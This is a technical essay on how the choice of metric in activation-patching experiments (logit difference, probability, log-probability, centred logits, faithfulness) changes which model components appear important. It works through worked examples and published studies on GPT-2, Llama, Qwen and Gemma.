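They rate the plain logit of the correct answer as a measure of whether the model favours Mary over John, independent of how likely it is to predict a name at all. But a head that adds 1 to every name's logit also adds 1 to Mary's. They warn that this metric can pick up components that contribute to many logits, and suggest centring as a remedy. However, centring leaves a boost to all names almost intact, as it did with the relation heads' boost to every country.

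They list inhibition as a flaw of the log-probability only, and write that the probability inherits saturation and unspecificity. The probability must also inherit inhibition, because it rises whenever its logarithm does. For small changes in the logits, the probability changes p(c) times as fast as the log-probability, so in the usual corrupted run, raising Mary's logit still increases the probability about twice as much as lowering John's by the same amount.

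The extra factor p(c) makes the probability insensitive to changes in the logit at both ends of its range. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. For example, it raises a token at 15% to 57%, but a token at 99% only to 99.9%.

They also rate accuracy and rank as unable to separate Mary from names in general. This is true if the researcher checks whether "Mary" is the top token in the whole vocabulary, since a boost to all names can lift it above "the". But it isn't true if the researcher checks only whether Mary beats John, which depends only on the sign of the logit difference. Both checks have a threshold, so a component that moves the logit difference from −0.5 to +0.5 changes the answer, while one that moves it from −4 to −1 appears to do nothing.

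With these corrections, the metrics compare as follows.

| Metric | Cancels a boost to all candidates | Adds promotion and suppression together | Saturates | Can show harm in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred logit of the correct answer | No | No | No | Yes |
| Log-probability | No | Yes | Near 100% | Yes |
| Probability | No | Yes | Near 0% and 100% | Hardly, if it starts near 0% |
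| Logit difference | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Top token in the vocabulary | No | Yes | Except at the threshold | Not if the answer is already wrong |
| Top token among the candidates | Yes | Yes | Except at the threshold | Not if the answer is already wrong |

The logit difference has only one unwanted entry here, and recording both answers' centred logits makes up for it. (It also has a weakness when a patch damages the model, which this table leaves out.)

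The choice of metric can change which layer looks decisive, even on a single prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 Medium, layer by layer, on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the correct answer jumped around layer 15, when its logit overtook those of the last few competitors. Its probability jumped around layer 17, although the logit difference rose only modestly there. When metrics give different results, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. They consider accuracy more suitable for confirming a finished circuit than for finding its parts.

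### The same patches, different heads

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda ran what they believe was the first systematic test of these choices, on GPT-2 models and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They compared the probability of the correct answer with the logit difference and with the KL divergence from the clean run's predictions, but did not test the log-probability.

When the second "John" in IOI sentences was replaced with "Mary", probability and logit difference detected the same five helpful heads. Among harmful heads, logit difference detected both Negative Name Movers, 10.7 and 11.10, but probability detected only 10.7.

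Mary's probability was already only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03. Zhang and Nanda's detection rule, two standard deviations from the mean effect, put the lower threshold at −0.027. To be detected, a head therefore had to remove nine tenths of that probability. Head 11.10 removed nearly three quarters of it, an effect of −0.022, so the rule missed it.

The probability could rise much further than it could fall. If we treat the averages as values for one typical prompt, head 11.10 divided the odds of "Mary" (its probability divided by that of all other tokens) by 3.8. A head that multiplied the odds by 3.8 would have raised the probability from 3% to 10.6%. This effect of +0.076 would have been almost five standard deviations above the mean, so a helpful head of the same strength would have been easy to detect. The two heads would have changed the log-probability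 by almost equal amounts, −1.3 and +1.3 nats. This failure is therefore specific to the probability and is no reason to prefer the logit difference to the log-probability.

The logit difference shows that head 11.10 hurts performance here, but not which name's logit it changes. In the corrupted run, the model is about to output "John", so a copy-suppression head should be lowering the logit for "John". The patch replaces that head's output with one that lowers the logit for "Mary". The logit difference probably falls both because the logit for "Mary" drops and because the logit for "John" rises.

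Other corrupted prompts confirm that the starting probability matters. With three unrelated names, the probability of "Mary" started at 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither negative head, while the logit difference could still detect them. With random noise on the second "John", the probability of "Mary" started at 0.13, and both metrics detected both heads. But the probability metric also marked head 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signalling the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupted the head's normal behaviour. The logit difference also gave head 0.10 a negative effect, but it was smaller and stayed within the threshold.

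A low starting probability can also hide helpful heads. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the two names in the first clause with random ones, they detected all three Name Movers using the logit difference but only head 9.9 using the probability.

The choice of metric also affected where in the sentence GPT-2 XL seemed to recall facts. Meng and colleagues argued in 2022 that MLPs do this mainly at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". To check this, Zhang and Nanda used 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token position. They then summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

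| Corrupted prompt | Ratio under probability | Ratio under logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| A similar subject in place of the original | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise on the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When probability is the metric, the last subject token dominates, much as Meng and colleagues claimed. With logit difference, it is only slightly ahead with token replacement and is behind the middle tokens with noise. Zhang and Nanda found the same discrepancy between the metrics with other window sizes and in GPT-J.

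Part of the explanation is probably that probability grows exponentially with the logit when it starts near zero. Suppose "Paris" starts at 0.1%, and one patch adds 2 to its logit while another adds 4. The second patch has twice the effect on the logit difference, but it raises the probability to 5.2%, while the first raises it to 0.7%, so the gain in probability is eight times as large. A moderate peak in logit difference therefore looks sharp when measured by probability.

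Suppression could also contribute. A patch that lowers the logit of "Rome" counts fully in the logit difference, but it barely raises the probability of "Paris" if that probability is tiny. If patches at the middle tokens mostly lowered the wrong city, they would look important only under the logit difference. The ratio under probability was 3.5 times the ratio under logit difference with token replacement, and 2.3 times with noise. Noise removes the original subject without introducing one associated with Rome, so the smaller gap is consistent with some suppression, though noise changes many other things. Measuring the logit of each city would help to decide between these explanations.

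In a small model that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation, logit difference and probability both detected heads 3.0 and 3.6, which move the name to the output. Logit difference also detected five other heads, most of them in earlier layers. More detections aren't necessarily better, but those of logit difference were mostly correct on another task, in which GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Earlier studies with more elaborate methods had implicated four of the heads that Zhang and Nanda found. Logit difference detected all four and one more, while probability detected three of them.

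Zhang and Nanda also examined a metric that Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan had designed in 2023 for arithmetic problems. It averages the relative gain in the right answer's probability and the relative loss in the wrong answer's, apparently so that both changes count. Suppose a patch raises the right answer's probability from 0.01% to 1% and lowers the wrong answer's from 90% to 45%. The metric divides the right answer's gain by its starting probability, which gives 99, and the wrong answer's loss by its final probability, which gives 1. The average is 50, nearly all of it from the right answer. In GPT-J, Zhang and Nanda found that the right answer's term usually dominated and produced an extremely sharp peak across layers.

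### Which wrong answers to subtract

The IOI task has an obvious wrong answer whose logit can be subtracted. When a task has four or ten options, a researcher can subtract the logit of one wrong answer, the mean logit of all the wrong answers, or the highest logit among them. These choices can give very different results. In the following example, A is correct, but the model gives B a much higher logit than A before any patch.

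| Patch | Logits of A, B, C, D | A minus D | A minus the mean of B, C and D | A minus the strongest rival | A's share of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 7, 1, 1 | +3 | +1 | −3 | 5% |
| Lower C and D by 3 | 4, 7, −2, −2 | +6 | +3 | −3 | 5% |
| Raise A by 2 | 6, 7, 1, 1 | +5 | +3 | −1 | 27% |
| Lower B by 6 | 4, 1, 1, 1 | +3 | +3 | +3 | 87% |

Subtracting the mean of the other options from A gives a positive score before any patch, even though the model almost always answers B. All three patches raise this score by 2, but the first leaves A's share unchanged and only the last changes the answer. Subtracting D alone is even worse for this prompt, because the score then rises most for the first patch and not at all for the last.

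The margin over the strongest rival tracks the model's answer better, but which rival is strongest can change during an experiment. If the last patch had lowered B by 10 instead of 6, the margin would still be +3, because C and D would have become the strongest rivals. A's share of the four options' total probability weights each rival by its probability. The logarithm of this share is the choice term from the split of the log-probability, so it still saturates when A has nearly all the probability.

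The mean also weighs promotion and suppression differently. Raising the correct answer by 1 adds 1 to the score, while lowering a single rival by 1 adds only 1 divided by the number of rivals. Suppression counts as much as promotion only if the component lowers all the rivals together.

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* uses a slightly different mean. Its authors, Poonia and Jain, had Llama 3.2 1B Instruct answer multiple-choice questions in the role of, for example, a "good student" or a "bad student". They selected questions that the model answered correctly in one role and incorrectly in another, and patched activations from the first run into the second. Their score is

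Δ = change in l(correct) − change in mean l(A, B, C, D),

where l is a logit and the mean includes the correct option. It equals three quarters of the score that subtracts the mean of the three wrong options. Every patch in the table above would therefore score 1.5 instead of 2. The factor doesn't affect the ranking of components, but it matters to anyone comparing the sizes of effects between studies.

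Poonia and Jain wanted the score to credit components that lower wrong options, but lowering one wrong option by 1 adds only 0.25, while raising the correct option by 1 adds 0.75. In the run they patched into, the model answered every question incorrectly, so at least one wrong option always ranked above the correct one. A component that lowered only that option would have received little credit. The early MLP layers and the middle attention layers scored highest, but the score doesn't show whether they raised the correct option or lowered the wrong ones.

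They also recorded whether the correct option became the highest of the four, which only the last patch in the table achieves. This check detects switches in the top answer that the mean can't reveal, but it misses changes too small to cause a switch. On average, negative roles lowered the correct answer's probability by only about 0.3 percentage points compared with positive ones. Many of the selected questions were therefore probably close to a tie, where a small effect is enough to change the top answer.

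In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 3 27B to rate its confidence in an answer it had already given, using a ten-option scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They defined the logit difference as the logit of the rating from the clean run minus the mean logit of the other nine. When they replaced the answer in the prompt with an uninformative average, this difference fell to nearly zero.

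The logit difference between the original rating and the mean of the nine alternatives can be zero in two ways. If all ten ratings have a logit of 5, the model is undecided, and the original rating has a probability of 10% among the ten. If the original has a logit of 5, "No chance" has 13 and the other eight have 4, the mean of the alternatives is also 5, but the original rating's probability is only about 0.03%. In the experiment, the model's stated confidence dropped to the lowest class, so the zero didn't simply reflect a lack of preference. The logit difference alone would not have shown this.

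Kumaran and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by reporting two other scores: the share of prompts on which the top rating changed, and the change in confidence, calculated from the midpoint of each rating's range ("Highly likely", for example, counts as 0.85). Only the change in confidence has a direction. The direction mattered when they swapped activations between prompts, because inserting any foreign activation can lower the original rating's logit. They swapped activations between prompts with different confidence and, as a control, between prompts with similar confidence. Activations from low-confidence prompts lowered the rating and those from high-confidence prompts raised it, by more than the control swaps changed it. The logit difference for the original rating could fall whether the rating went up or down.

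Logit difference can also mislead when it compares sets of answers that differ in size. For the task with the war that began in 1745, Zhang and Nanda added up the logits of all later years and subtracted the sum for all earlier ones. There are 54 two-digit numbers above 45 and 45 below it, so a component that adds 1 to every logit would raise this difference by 9. With a starting year of 1720, the same component would raise it by 59. The boost would cancel only when averaged over prompts with early and late starting years. Subtracting the mean logit of the earlier years from that of the later ones would cancel it on every prompt.

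### Scoring one answer's logit alone

Some studies don't subtract anything. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, investigated how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B answer multiple-choice questions. They propose that the models choose the winning option soon after reading the list, but work out which letter to output only just before answering. In their patching experiments, the corrupted prompt either gives the correct option a different letter or swaps its text with that of another option. They normalise the effect in the usual way, but use only the logit of the clean run's answer. (They call the result "faithfulness", a term that other studies use for how well a proposed circuit works by itself.)

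Lowering a wrong letter's logit can't raise this score, but the score also doesn't show what happened to the other letters.

| Run | Logit of A | Logit of B | Score from A alone | Score from A minus B | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 20 | 12 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Corrupted | 12 | 20 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patch that moves both letters | 19 | 13 | 0.88 | 0.88 | A |
| Patch that raises only A | 19 | 20 | 0.88 | 0.44 | B |
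| Patch that raises both letters by 7 | 19 | 27 | 0.88 | 0 | B |

The last row is fairly unlikely in this study, because both prompts call for one of the same four letters. The row above it is harder to rule out. Some scores exceeded 1 at the opening bracket just before the answer. Wong and colleagues suggest that the patch had isolated something closely tied to the model's answer, but a patch that raised the logits of all four letters, or even of every token, could also push A's raw logit above its clean value.

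Some of Wong and colleagues' other tests don't depend on logits. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to identify the winning option, then shuffled the letters without moving the texts. Immediately after the list of options, the probe could still identify which position held the winning text but not which letter now labelled it. Near the answer, it could identify the letter but not the position. Unspecificity can't explain this result, which supports the order in which the two kinds of information appear. They acknowledge that it doesn't show that the model uses the information in that form.

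They tested this by patching along a single direction. For each option, they took the activation at the line break after it and changed only the part that a second probe had linked to the option being correct:

patched = corrupted + (s clean − s corrupted) · w,

where w is the probe's direction and s is the activation's value along it. When the letters had been swapped, copying each value to the option with the same letter gave a score of 0.87 in Llama, while copying it to the option with the same text gave −0.01. A patch that boosted all letters might be expected to score well in both cases, so this contrast seems to exclude one.

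We think the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. If "white" is the correct text in both prompts, the value along w should be nearly the same in both, so copying it from one "white" to the other changes almost nothing. We would then expect a score near zero whatever the patch does to the other letters. Moving the mark of correctness to a third option, C, would be more informative. A should then rise if patching along the direction raises letters in general, but not if the direction selects a particular option.

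A patch can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and recording all four logits would not rule this out. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this for patches along one direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is +1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run, but no later component uses it. The second is 0 in both runs, but changing it would change the answer. Patching the corrupted run along the diagonal between them turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The difference in the first coordinate has now changed the second, which changes the answer, although neither coordinate determines the answer in normal use.

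Makelov and colleagues found such cases inside MLP layers, using directions optimised to change the output. They argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to the problem. Wong and colleagues patched the residual stream and trained their directions to read correctness, so the risk is probably smaller in their study. Still, centred logits for A to D could show only that the patch raises A relative to the other options, not that the model normally uses this direction to choose A.

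### Answers with more than one token

All these scores assume that the answer is one token, or that its first token identifies it. Kumaran and colleagues reworded their ratings so that each began with a different token. In another version, Gemma gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and they compared the first digit's logit with the mean logit of the other nine digits. This misses some large changes, such as from 12 to 100, because both numbers begin with 1. They also recorded the change in the whole number to catch these.

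Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, scored complete answers to study how two vision-language models read the value of a bar in a chart. They summed the log-probabilities of each candidate answer's tokens, conditioning each token on the earlier ones in that answer. They then subtracted the total for the altered chart's answer from the total for the original chart's answer, and normalised the result. When the two charts differed in the height of a bar, patching the image region around its top restored 0.78 of this margin in Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and 0.94 in InternVL3.5-8B. Patching the unchanged body of the bar restored only 0.33 and 0.49, respectively.

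With several tokens, the difference in log-probabilities is no longer just a difference in logits. If each digit is one token, the margin between 35 and 40 is

log P(35) − log P(40) = z(3) − z(4) + log P(5 after 3) − log P(0 after 4).

The softmax term cancels for the first digit, because both answers start from the same context. It doesn't cancel for the second digit, because the context then contains a "3" in one case and a "4" in the other. If digits have 60% of the probability after "3" and 90% after "4", a component that raises all digit logits equally at this step can add up to 0.41 nats to the margin in favour of 35, without any information about the chart. The effect is small if digits have nearly all the probability at both steps, so it is worth checking the total digit probability before treating the margin as immune to unspecificity.

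## When damage to the model looks like recovery

A patch can raise the logit difference without giving the model any useful information. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this for denoising, because the corrupted run usually gives the wrong answer a high probability. A patch that "indiscriminately damages the model" makes its predictions more even, which lowers the wrong answer's probability the most. The logit difference then rises, as it would if the patch had restored part of the behaviour.

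### From a flat output to a score of 0.5

Suppose the logit difference between Mary and John is 3.5 in the clean run and −3.5 in the corrupted run, and a patch damages the model so badly that it gives every token the same probability. Mary and John then have equal logits, so the difference is 0 and the normalised score is (0 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.5. The patch appears to restore half of the behaviour, although the model now gives names no higher probability than any other token.

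The damage shows up in the log-probability of "Mary". In the usual corrupted run, "Mary" has a probability of 3%, or a log-probability of −3.5. If all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are equally likely, its log-probability falls by 7.3 nats to −10.8.

Milder damage has a smaller effect of the same kind. If a patch multiplies every centred logit by a factor a between 0 and 1, the normalised score is

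(1 − a) × (−LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted).

In the example this equals (1 − a)/2, so a patch that shrinks all the logits by 20% scores 0.1, which is easy to mistake for the effect of one useful head. The formula also gives the maximum score from flattening, reached when the output is completely flat. This is 0.75 for a clean difference of 2 and a corrupted difference of −6. If the corrupted run gives both answers equal logits, flattening leaves the score at 0, and if it still gives the right answer the higher logit, flattening lowers the score. Corrupted IOI prompts with three unrelated names therefore have an advantage, because their logit difference should be near 0 before patching.

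A damaged model may also predict tokens by how common they are, instead of giving them all the same probability. If the damaged model makes "John" 2.5 times as likely as "Mary", in line with how often the two names occur, the patch scores 0.37 on prompts where "Mary" is right and 0.63 on prompts where "John" is right. A researcher who tested only the "John" prompts would see more than half of the behaviour appear to return.

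### Which other measure reveals the damage

Heimersheim and Nanda rate each metric on whether it gives false positives when a patch breaks the model. They answer "yes" for the logit difference, "maybe" for the plain logit, and "no" for the log-probability, the probability and accuracy. The "no" is correct for accuracy if the damage only flattens the output, because multiplying all the logits by the same positive factor doesn't change their order. Whether it is correct for the log-probability depends on the right answer's probability before the patch.

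When a factor a multiplies all the logits, the slope of log p(c) with respect to a is

z(c) − Σ p(v) z(v),

which is the right answer's logit minus the average logit, weighted by probability. Flattening reduces a. Mild flattening therefore raises log p(c) whenever the right answer's logit is below this average, as it is when the model is confident in a wrong answer.

For example, in a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the wrong answer might have a logit of 30, the right answer 18 and all other tokens 0.

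| Measure | Before the patch | All logits halved | Flat output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −12 | −6 | 0 |
| Log-probability of the right answer | −12.0 | −6.0 | −11.9 |
| Centred logit of the right answer | 18 | 9 | 0 |

Halving the logits improves both the logit difference and the log-probability, even though the patch has only weakened the model's predictions. The centred logit falls, so it is the safer check in this case. In the experiment with "short" and "long" as answers, the two logits also differed by about 12, so the log-probabilities would not reliably have revealed this kind of damage.

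Damage is harder to recognise in noising experiments, where every metric is supposed to get worse. Flattening the clean IOI run lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0 and the log-probability of "Mary" from about −0.7 to −10.8, so the damaged component looks necessary by both measures. One warning sign is that −10.8 is far below the corrupted run's −3.5. We would not expect a patch that only transferred the corrupted prompt's information to do so much worse than the corrupted prompt.

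### When the wrong answer falls under every patch

Recording both answers' logits helps to diagnose a patch, but a fall in the wrong answer's logit is weak evidence of recovery. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) shows this with words that a prompt redefines. A typical prompt states that in a certain game "small" means "big", then asks for a synonym of "small". The right answer is "big", but the ordinary meaning of "small" favours "tiny". A neutral prompt replaces "small" with a word that has little meaning of its own, such as "object". Compared with the neutral prompt, the familiar meaning reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 1.3 to 2.7 nats on average, across 11 open models and several kinds of redefinition.

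Wang then patched the residual stream from the neutral prompt into the conflicting one in five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The patch covered three positions: the word being defined, the right answer where it appears in the definition, and the defined word where it appears in the question. Each model had 32 test items, except Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which had 14. Every item redefined a word as its opposite. The patch recovered 0.92 to 1.06 of the lost lead.

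Two controls used activations from other items' neutral prompts (donors). The first kept the activations for the two occurrences of the defined word and replaced only the activation at the right answer. Recovery fell in all 142 combinations of item and model. The second, donor shuffling, took all three activations from a different item. Average recovery never rose above zero in 50 random reassignments per model. The table shows the changes in the two logits for the matched patch and the first control.

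| Model | Right answer, matched | Wrong answer, matched | Recovery, matched | Right answer, donor | Wrong answer, donor | Recovery, donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −1.39 | −3.13 | 0.99 | −12.79 | −5.34 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | −6.97 | −11.05 | 0.92 | −16.48 | −13.70 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.17 | −3.72 | 1.05 | −8.04 | −6.02 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B-Instruct | −1.78 | −5.60 | 1.04 | −16.92 | −8.03 | −2.43 |
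| OLMo-1B | −1.38 | −3.41 | 1.06 | −7.68 | −5.50 | −1.14 |

The wrong answer's logit fell by 3.1 to 11.1 under the matched patch and by 5.3 to 13.7 under the two controls. Judged by this logit alone, the controls would seem at least as successful. But the right answer's logit changed little under the matched patch in four of the models, while it fell by 7.6 to 16.9 under the controls. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct is an exception, because its right answer's logit fell by 7 even under the matched patch, and its score recovered only because the wrong answer's logit fell more.

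Wang doesn't state whether these logits are centred. They may well be, because the experiments used the TransformerLens software library, which centres logits by default according to Heimersheim and Nanda. If they aren't, the changes for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, −6.97 for the right answer and −11.05 for the wrong one, could mean that the whole vocabulary fell by about 7 and the wrong answer by another 4, or that the vocabulary fell by about 11 and the right answer gained 4 relative to it. This affects the claim that the wrong answer fell in every condition, but not the recovery scores. Comparing both answers with a control word would remove the doubt.

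These donor patches made the lead smaller, so they are not cases of the false positive that Heimersheim and Nanda describe. They might not have revealed one either. In a worked example with a different kind of redefinition, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct preferred the right answer by 16.8 nats on the neutral prompt and still by 8.0 nats on the conflicting one. Flattening would lower such a lead, so we would expect simple damage to give a donor patch a poor score whenever the model already prefers the right answer.

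The controls rule out that any neutral activations in these three positions would restore the lead, but they don't show what has to match. Donor items usually have a different right answer, so a donor for "small means big" might come from a prompt that defines a word as "cold". In three of the five models, Wang patched at the input to layer 2 or 3, where the activation probably still represents little more than the word itself. The control may then amount to changing the definition to "object means cold", which would be expected to reduce support for "big". Wang acknowledges that separating the word from its connection to the context would require donors with the same right answer.

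It would also help to record the donor's answer. If the patch raises "cold" or similar words, the model is still following a definition, but the wrong one. If no plausible answer rises, the patch has probably damaged the model.

### A specificity threshold set in advance

Another way to check a patch is to apply it where it should have no effect. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied questions with an unstated condition, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The car has to be there, so the right answer is to drive, even though the short distance suggests walking. They wrote several versions of each of 100 scenarios. One left the condition unstated, one stated it, and one changed the scenario so that the condition no longer applied.

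They ran the explicit version, saved the activation at the last token in one layer, and patched it into each of the other two versions. They had decided beforehand to count the patch as a success only if it increased the right answer's lead over the tempting one by more than 1 nat where the condition applied, and changed the corresponding gap by no more than 1 nat where it didn't.

| Model | Gap where the condition applies | Change | Gap where it doesn't apply | Change |
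|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 1.40 to 7.78 | +6.38 | 1.66 to 0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.49 to 0.42 | −0.07 | 0.05 to 0.07 | +0.03 |

Qwen3-14B met both requirements. Flattening can't plausibly explain its result, because the average lead was already positive and flattening would have moved it towards 0. The second requirement guards against another false positive, a patch that simply promotes "drive" on every prompt. Such a patch would help when the car is needed, but it should have an effect of similar size when the car isn't needed. The observed effect was less than a seventh as large when the car wasn't needed.

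However, 0.84 is close to the limit of 1 nat and about half of the original gap of 1.66. The patch would have failed with a limit of half a nat. An average can also hide effects that cancel. A patch that added 5 nats on half of the prompts and subtracted 5 on the rest would have an average effect of zero. Reporting the share of prompts that stay within the limit would be more informative.

GPT-OSS-20B met the second requirement only because the patch did almost nothing, so the second requirement is useful only together with the first. Li and colleagues patched only one layer and note that patching several might have worked for this model.

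Both thresholds apply to the gap between the two answers' logits, so they don't show which logit moved, or whether the activation had to come from the same scenario. Li and colleagues mention a donor-shuffling control but report no result for it. To check whether models respond to the stated condition or merely to a longer prompt, they also wrote versions with an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place. Qwen3-14B answered 94% of the explicit prompts correctly but only 69% of those with the irrelevant sentence. Using the irrelevant-sentence prompts as donors would show how much of the 6.38 nats comes from adding any sentence.

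### Random vectors of the same size

A donor activation still carries information from another prompt. To test the effect of the disturbance alone, a researcher can replace the patch with a random change of the same size:

patched = corrupted + ‖clean − corrupted‖ · r,

where the bars denote the norm, or length, of the difference between the two activations, and r is a random direction of length 1. If many such changes raise the score, part of the real patch's effect may be damage.

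*Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (Chen, 2026) used this kind of control for a different intervention, which placed a short sequence of learned vectors before a prompt that asks whether a logical argument is valid or whether a set of statements can all be true. Training adjusted the vectors to turn correct answers into a chosen wrong answer. The controls were the same number of random vectors with the same norm.

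In all 16 comparisons on two models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma 4 31B, the learned vectors changed more of the targeted answers than the random vectors did, by 37 to 99 percentage points. When Chen reworded the arguments for Gemma, the learned vectors changed 56.2% of correct "valid" answers to "invalid", while the random ones changed 0.5%. Ordinary sensitivity to extra input therefore doesn't explain the main effect.

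In the same test, however, the random vectors turned 4.3% of correct "invalid" answers into "valid", and this rose to 9.7% when Chen rephrased the whole prompt. These changes would have counted as successes in an experiment designed to produce "valid" answers. In one test with Qwen3.6, random vectors also changed 24.0% of the targeted answers, compared with 93.6% for the learned ones. It is therefore worth testing both directions and reporting the spread of random results as well as their average.

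Comparison with random vectors also doesn't test whether a simple preference for one answer explains the result. Adding 2 to the score of the chosen answer on every Qwen3.6 prompt, as Chen did, changed 75.0% of the targeted answers in one task and 78.3% in the other, without damaging any answers that already matched the chosen one. A learned prefix can therefore do much better than random vectors just by making the model favour "invalid" on every prompt. Chen concludes that such a broad preference accounts for most of the effect.

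Random directions may be too weak a baseline for activation patching. A model probably responds less to a random direction than to the directions its own components write in, so a real activation from an unrelated prompt may do more damage than a random vector of the same norm. Chen's experiments include a stricter comparison that keeps the learned vectors but changes their order. Reordering preserved much of the effect in Qwen3-8B, weakened it in Qwen3.6 and removed most of it in Gemma. The equivalent for patching is to use real activations from the wrong item or position.

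Flattening could also affect an activation-patching experiment by Chen. He selected cases where the learned vectors had changed the answer, then copied activations from the run without those vectors into the run with them. A score of 1 meant that the patch removed the vectors' whole effect. Because the two runs preferred opposite answers, an output with no preference would score between 0 and 1, or exactly 0.5 if the two preferences were equally strong. Patching every token of the original prompt in a late layer scored 0.74 to 0.82, more than flattening alone could produce if the preferences were equally strong. Patching only the last position in Qwen3-8B scored 0.43, which could reflect either partial restoration or a partly flattened output. The two answers' centred logits would help distinguish these.

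### When the patch removes the conflict

A patch can also improve the answer by making the problem easier. This matters for research on how models settle conflicts between pieces of evidence, because the clean prompt usually contains no conflict.

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave models several solved problems with a hidden arithmetic operator, such as "2 ? 3 = 5", and asked them to infer the operator and apply it to a new problem. Changing one solution to fit another operator, for example from 5 to 6, lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across their models and two tasks. When this change made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the misleading example 81% of the time.

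They used direct logit attribution to find late heads whose support for the right operator over the misleading one dropped most after the change. Suppose a researcher wanted to know which heads resolve the conflict, and patched in the output of one of these heads from the prompt without the misleading example. That output would favour addition because every example in that prompt fits addition. The score would rise, and the head would seem to resolve the conflict correctly, even though the prompt its output came from contained no conflict.

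The controls described so far might all miss this. The patch is specific to the item and adds support for the right answer, and neither a random vector nor a donor from a problem with a different operator should work as well. The score is evidence that the patch carries relevant information, but we can't infer from it how the model weighs one misleading example against several good ones.

Jiao and colleagues instead removed heads while leaving the misleading example in the prompt. Removing 5 to 10 of the late heads raised accuracy by a relative 0.9% to 10.3%, depending on the model and the number of heads. Removing equally many random heads lowered it by 0.4% to 4.9%, so the gains don't come from removing just any heads. This comparison is fairest if the random heads come from the same layers as the late heads, since removing early heads may do a different amount of damage. Several of the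 gains were no larger than their reported uncertainty, and the result is much clearer in Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model, than in the others.

These ablations suggest that the heads contribute to the errors, but they don't identify the components that resolve the conflict when the model succeeds. Wang's experiment has a similar limit. The neutral prompt never contains "small", so nothing in it favours "tiny", and copying its activations removes much of the reason for the wrong answer. The recovery shows where the interference enters, but not how a model successfully overrides a familiar meaning.

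A better test would use two prompts that both contain the conflict. Jiao and colleagues found that the harm done by a misleading example depends on its position in the list, so there should be pairs of prompts that differ only in that position, where the model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. The last token from the successful run could then be patched into the failed one. A head that raised the right answer's centred logit in this test would be a better candidate for resolving the conflict, although it might still only be passing on a result computed in an earlier layer.

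## Scoring a whole circuit

Testing components one at a time produces a list of heads, MLPs and connections that seem to matter. The list may still explain the behaviour poorly, because some components compensate for others and some cancel each other out. Researchers therefore also test the proposed circuit as a whole by disabling the rest of the model and measuring how much of the full model's score remains. They call this the circuit's faithfulness.

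### Disabling everything else

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes the test for circuits made of edges. An edge connects one component's output to another's input, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. The test has the following steps.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run the model on the clean prompt. Wherever one component reads from another through an edge in the circuit, leave the connection alone. Wherever the edge is outside the circuit, pass on the saved corrupted output instead.
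3. Record the score at the end, for example the logit difference.

The input to a component v is therefore

Σ [ i(u,v) · z(u) + (1 − i(u,v)) · z′(u) ],

where the sum runs over all earlier components u, i(u,v) is 1 for edges in the circuit and 0 for the rest, z(u) is u's output in the current run, and z′(u) is its saved corrupted output. If m is the average score over many prompts,

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

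where "empty" means a run with every edge corrupted. This is the normalised score from activation patching, applied to a whole circuit. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that have 1–2% of the edges and a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

### Leaving out the negative components

Suppose the helpful components of a model add 6 to the logit difference and its negative components subtract 3, so the full model has a logit difference of 3. With everything corrupted, the difference is 0.

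| What the circuit keeps | Logit difference | Faithfulness | Logit difference if only the circuit is disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| Half of the helpful part (+3), nothing negative | 3 | 100% | 0 |
| All of the helpful part (+6), nothing negative | 6 | 200% | −3 |
| Half of each (+3 and −1.5) | 1.5 | 50% | 1.5 |

The second circuit gets a perfect score although it lacks half of the helpful part and all of the negative part. The fourth has as much of the helpful part and more of the negative part, but scores only 50%. Heimersheim and Nanda called this "an unsolved problem" in 2024.

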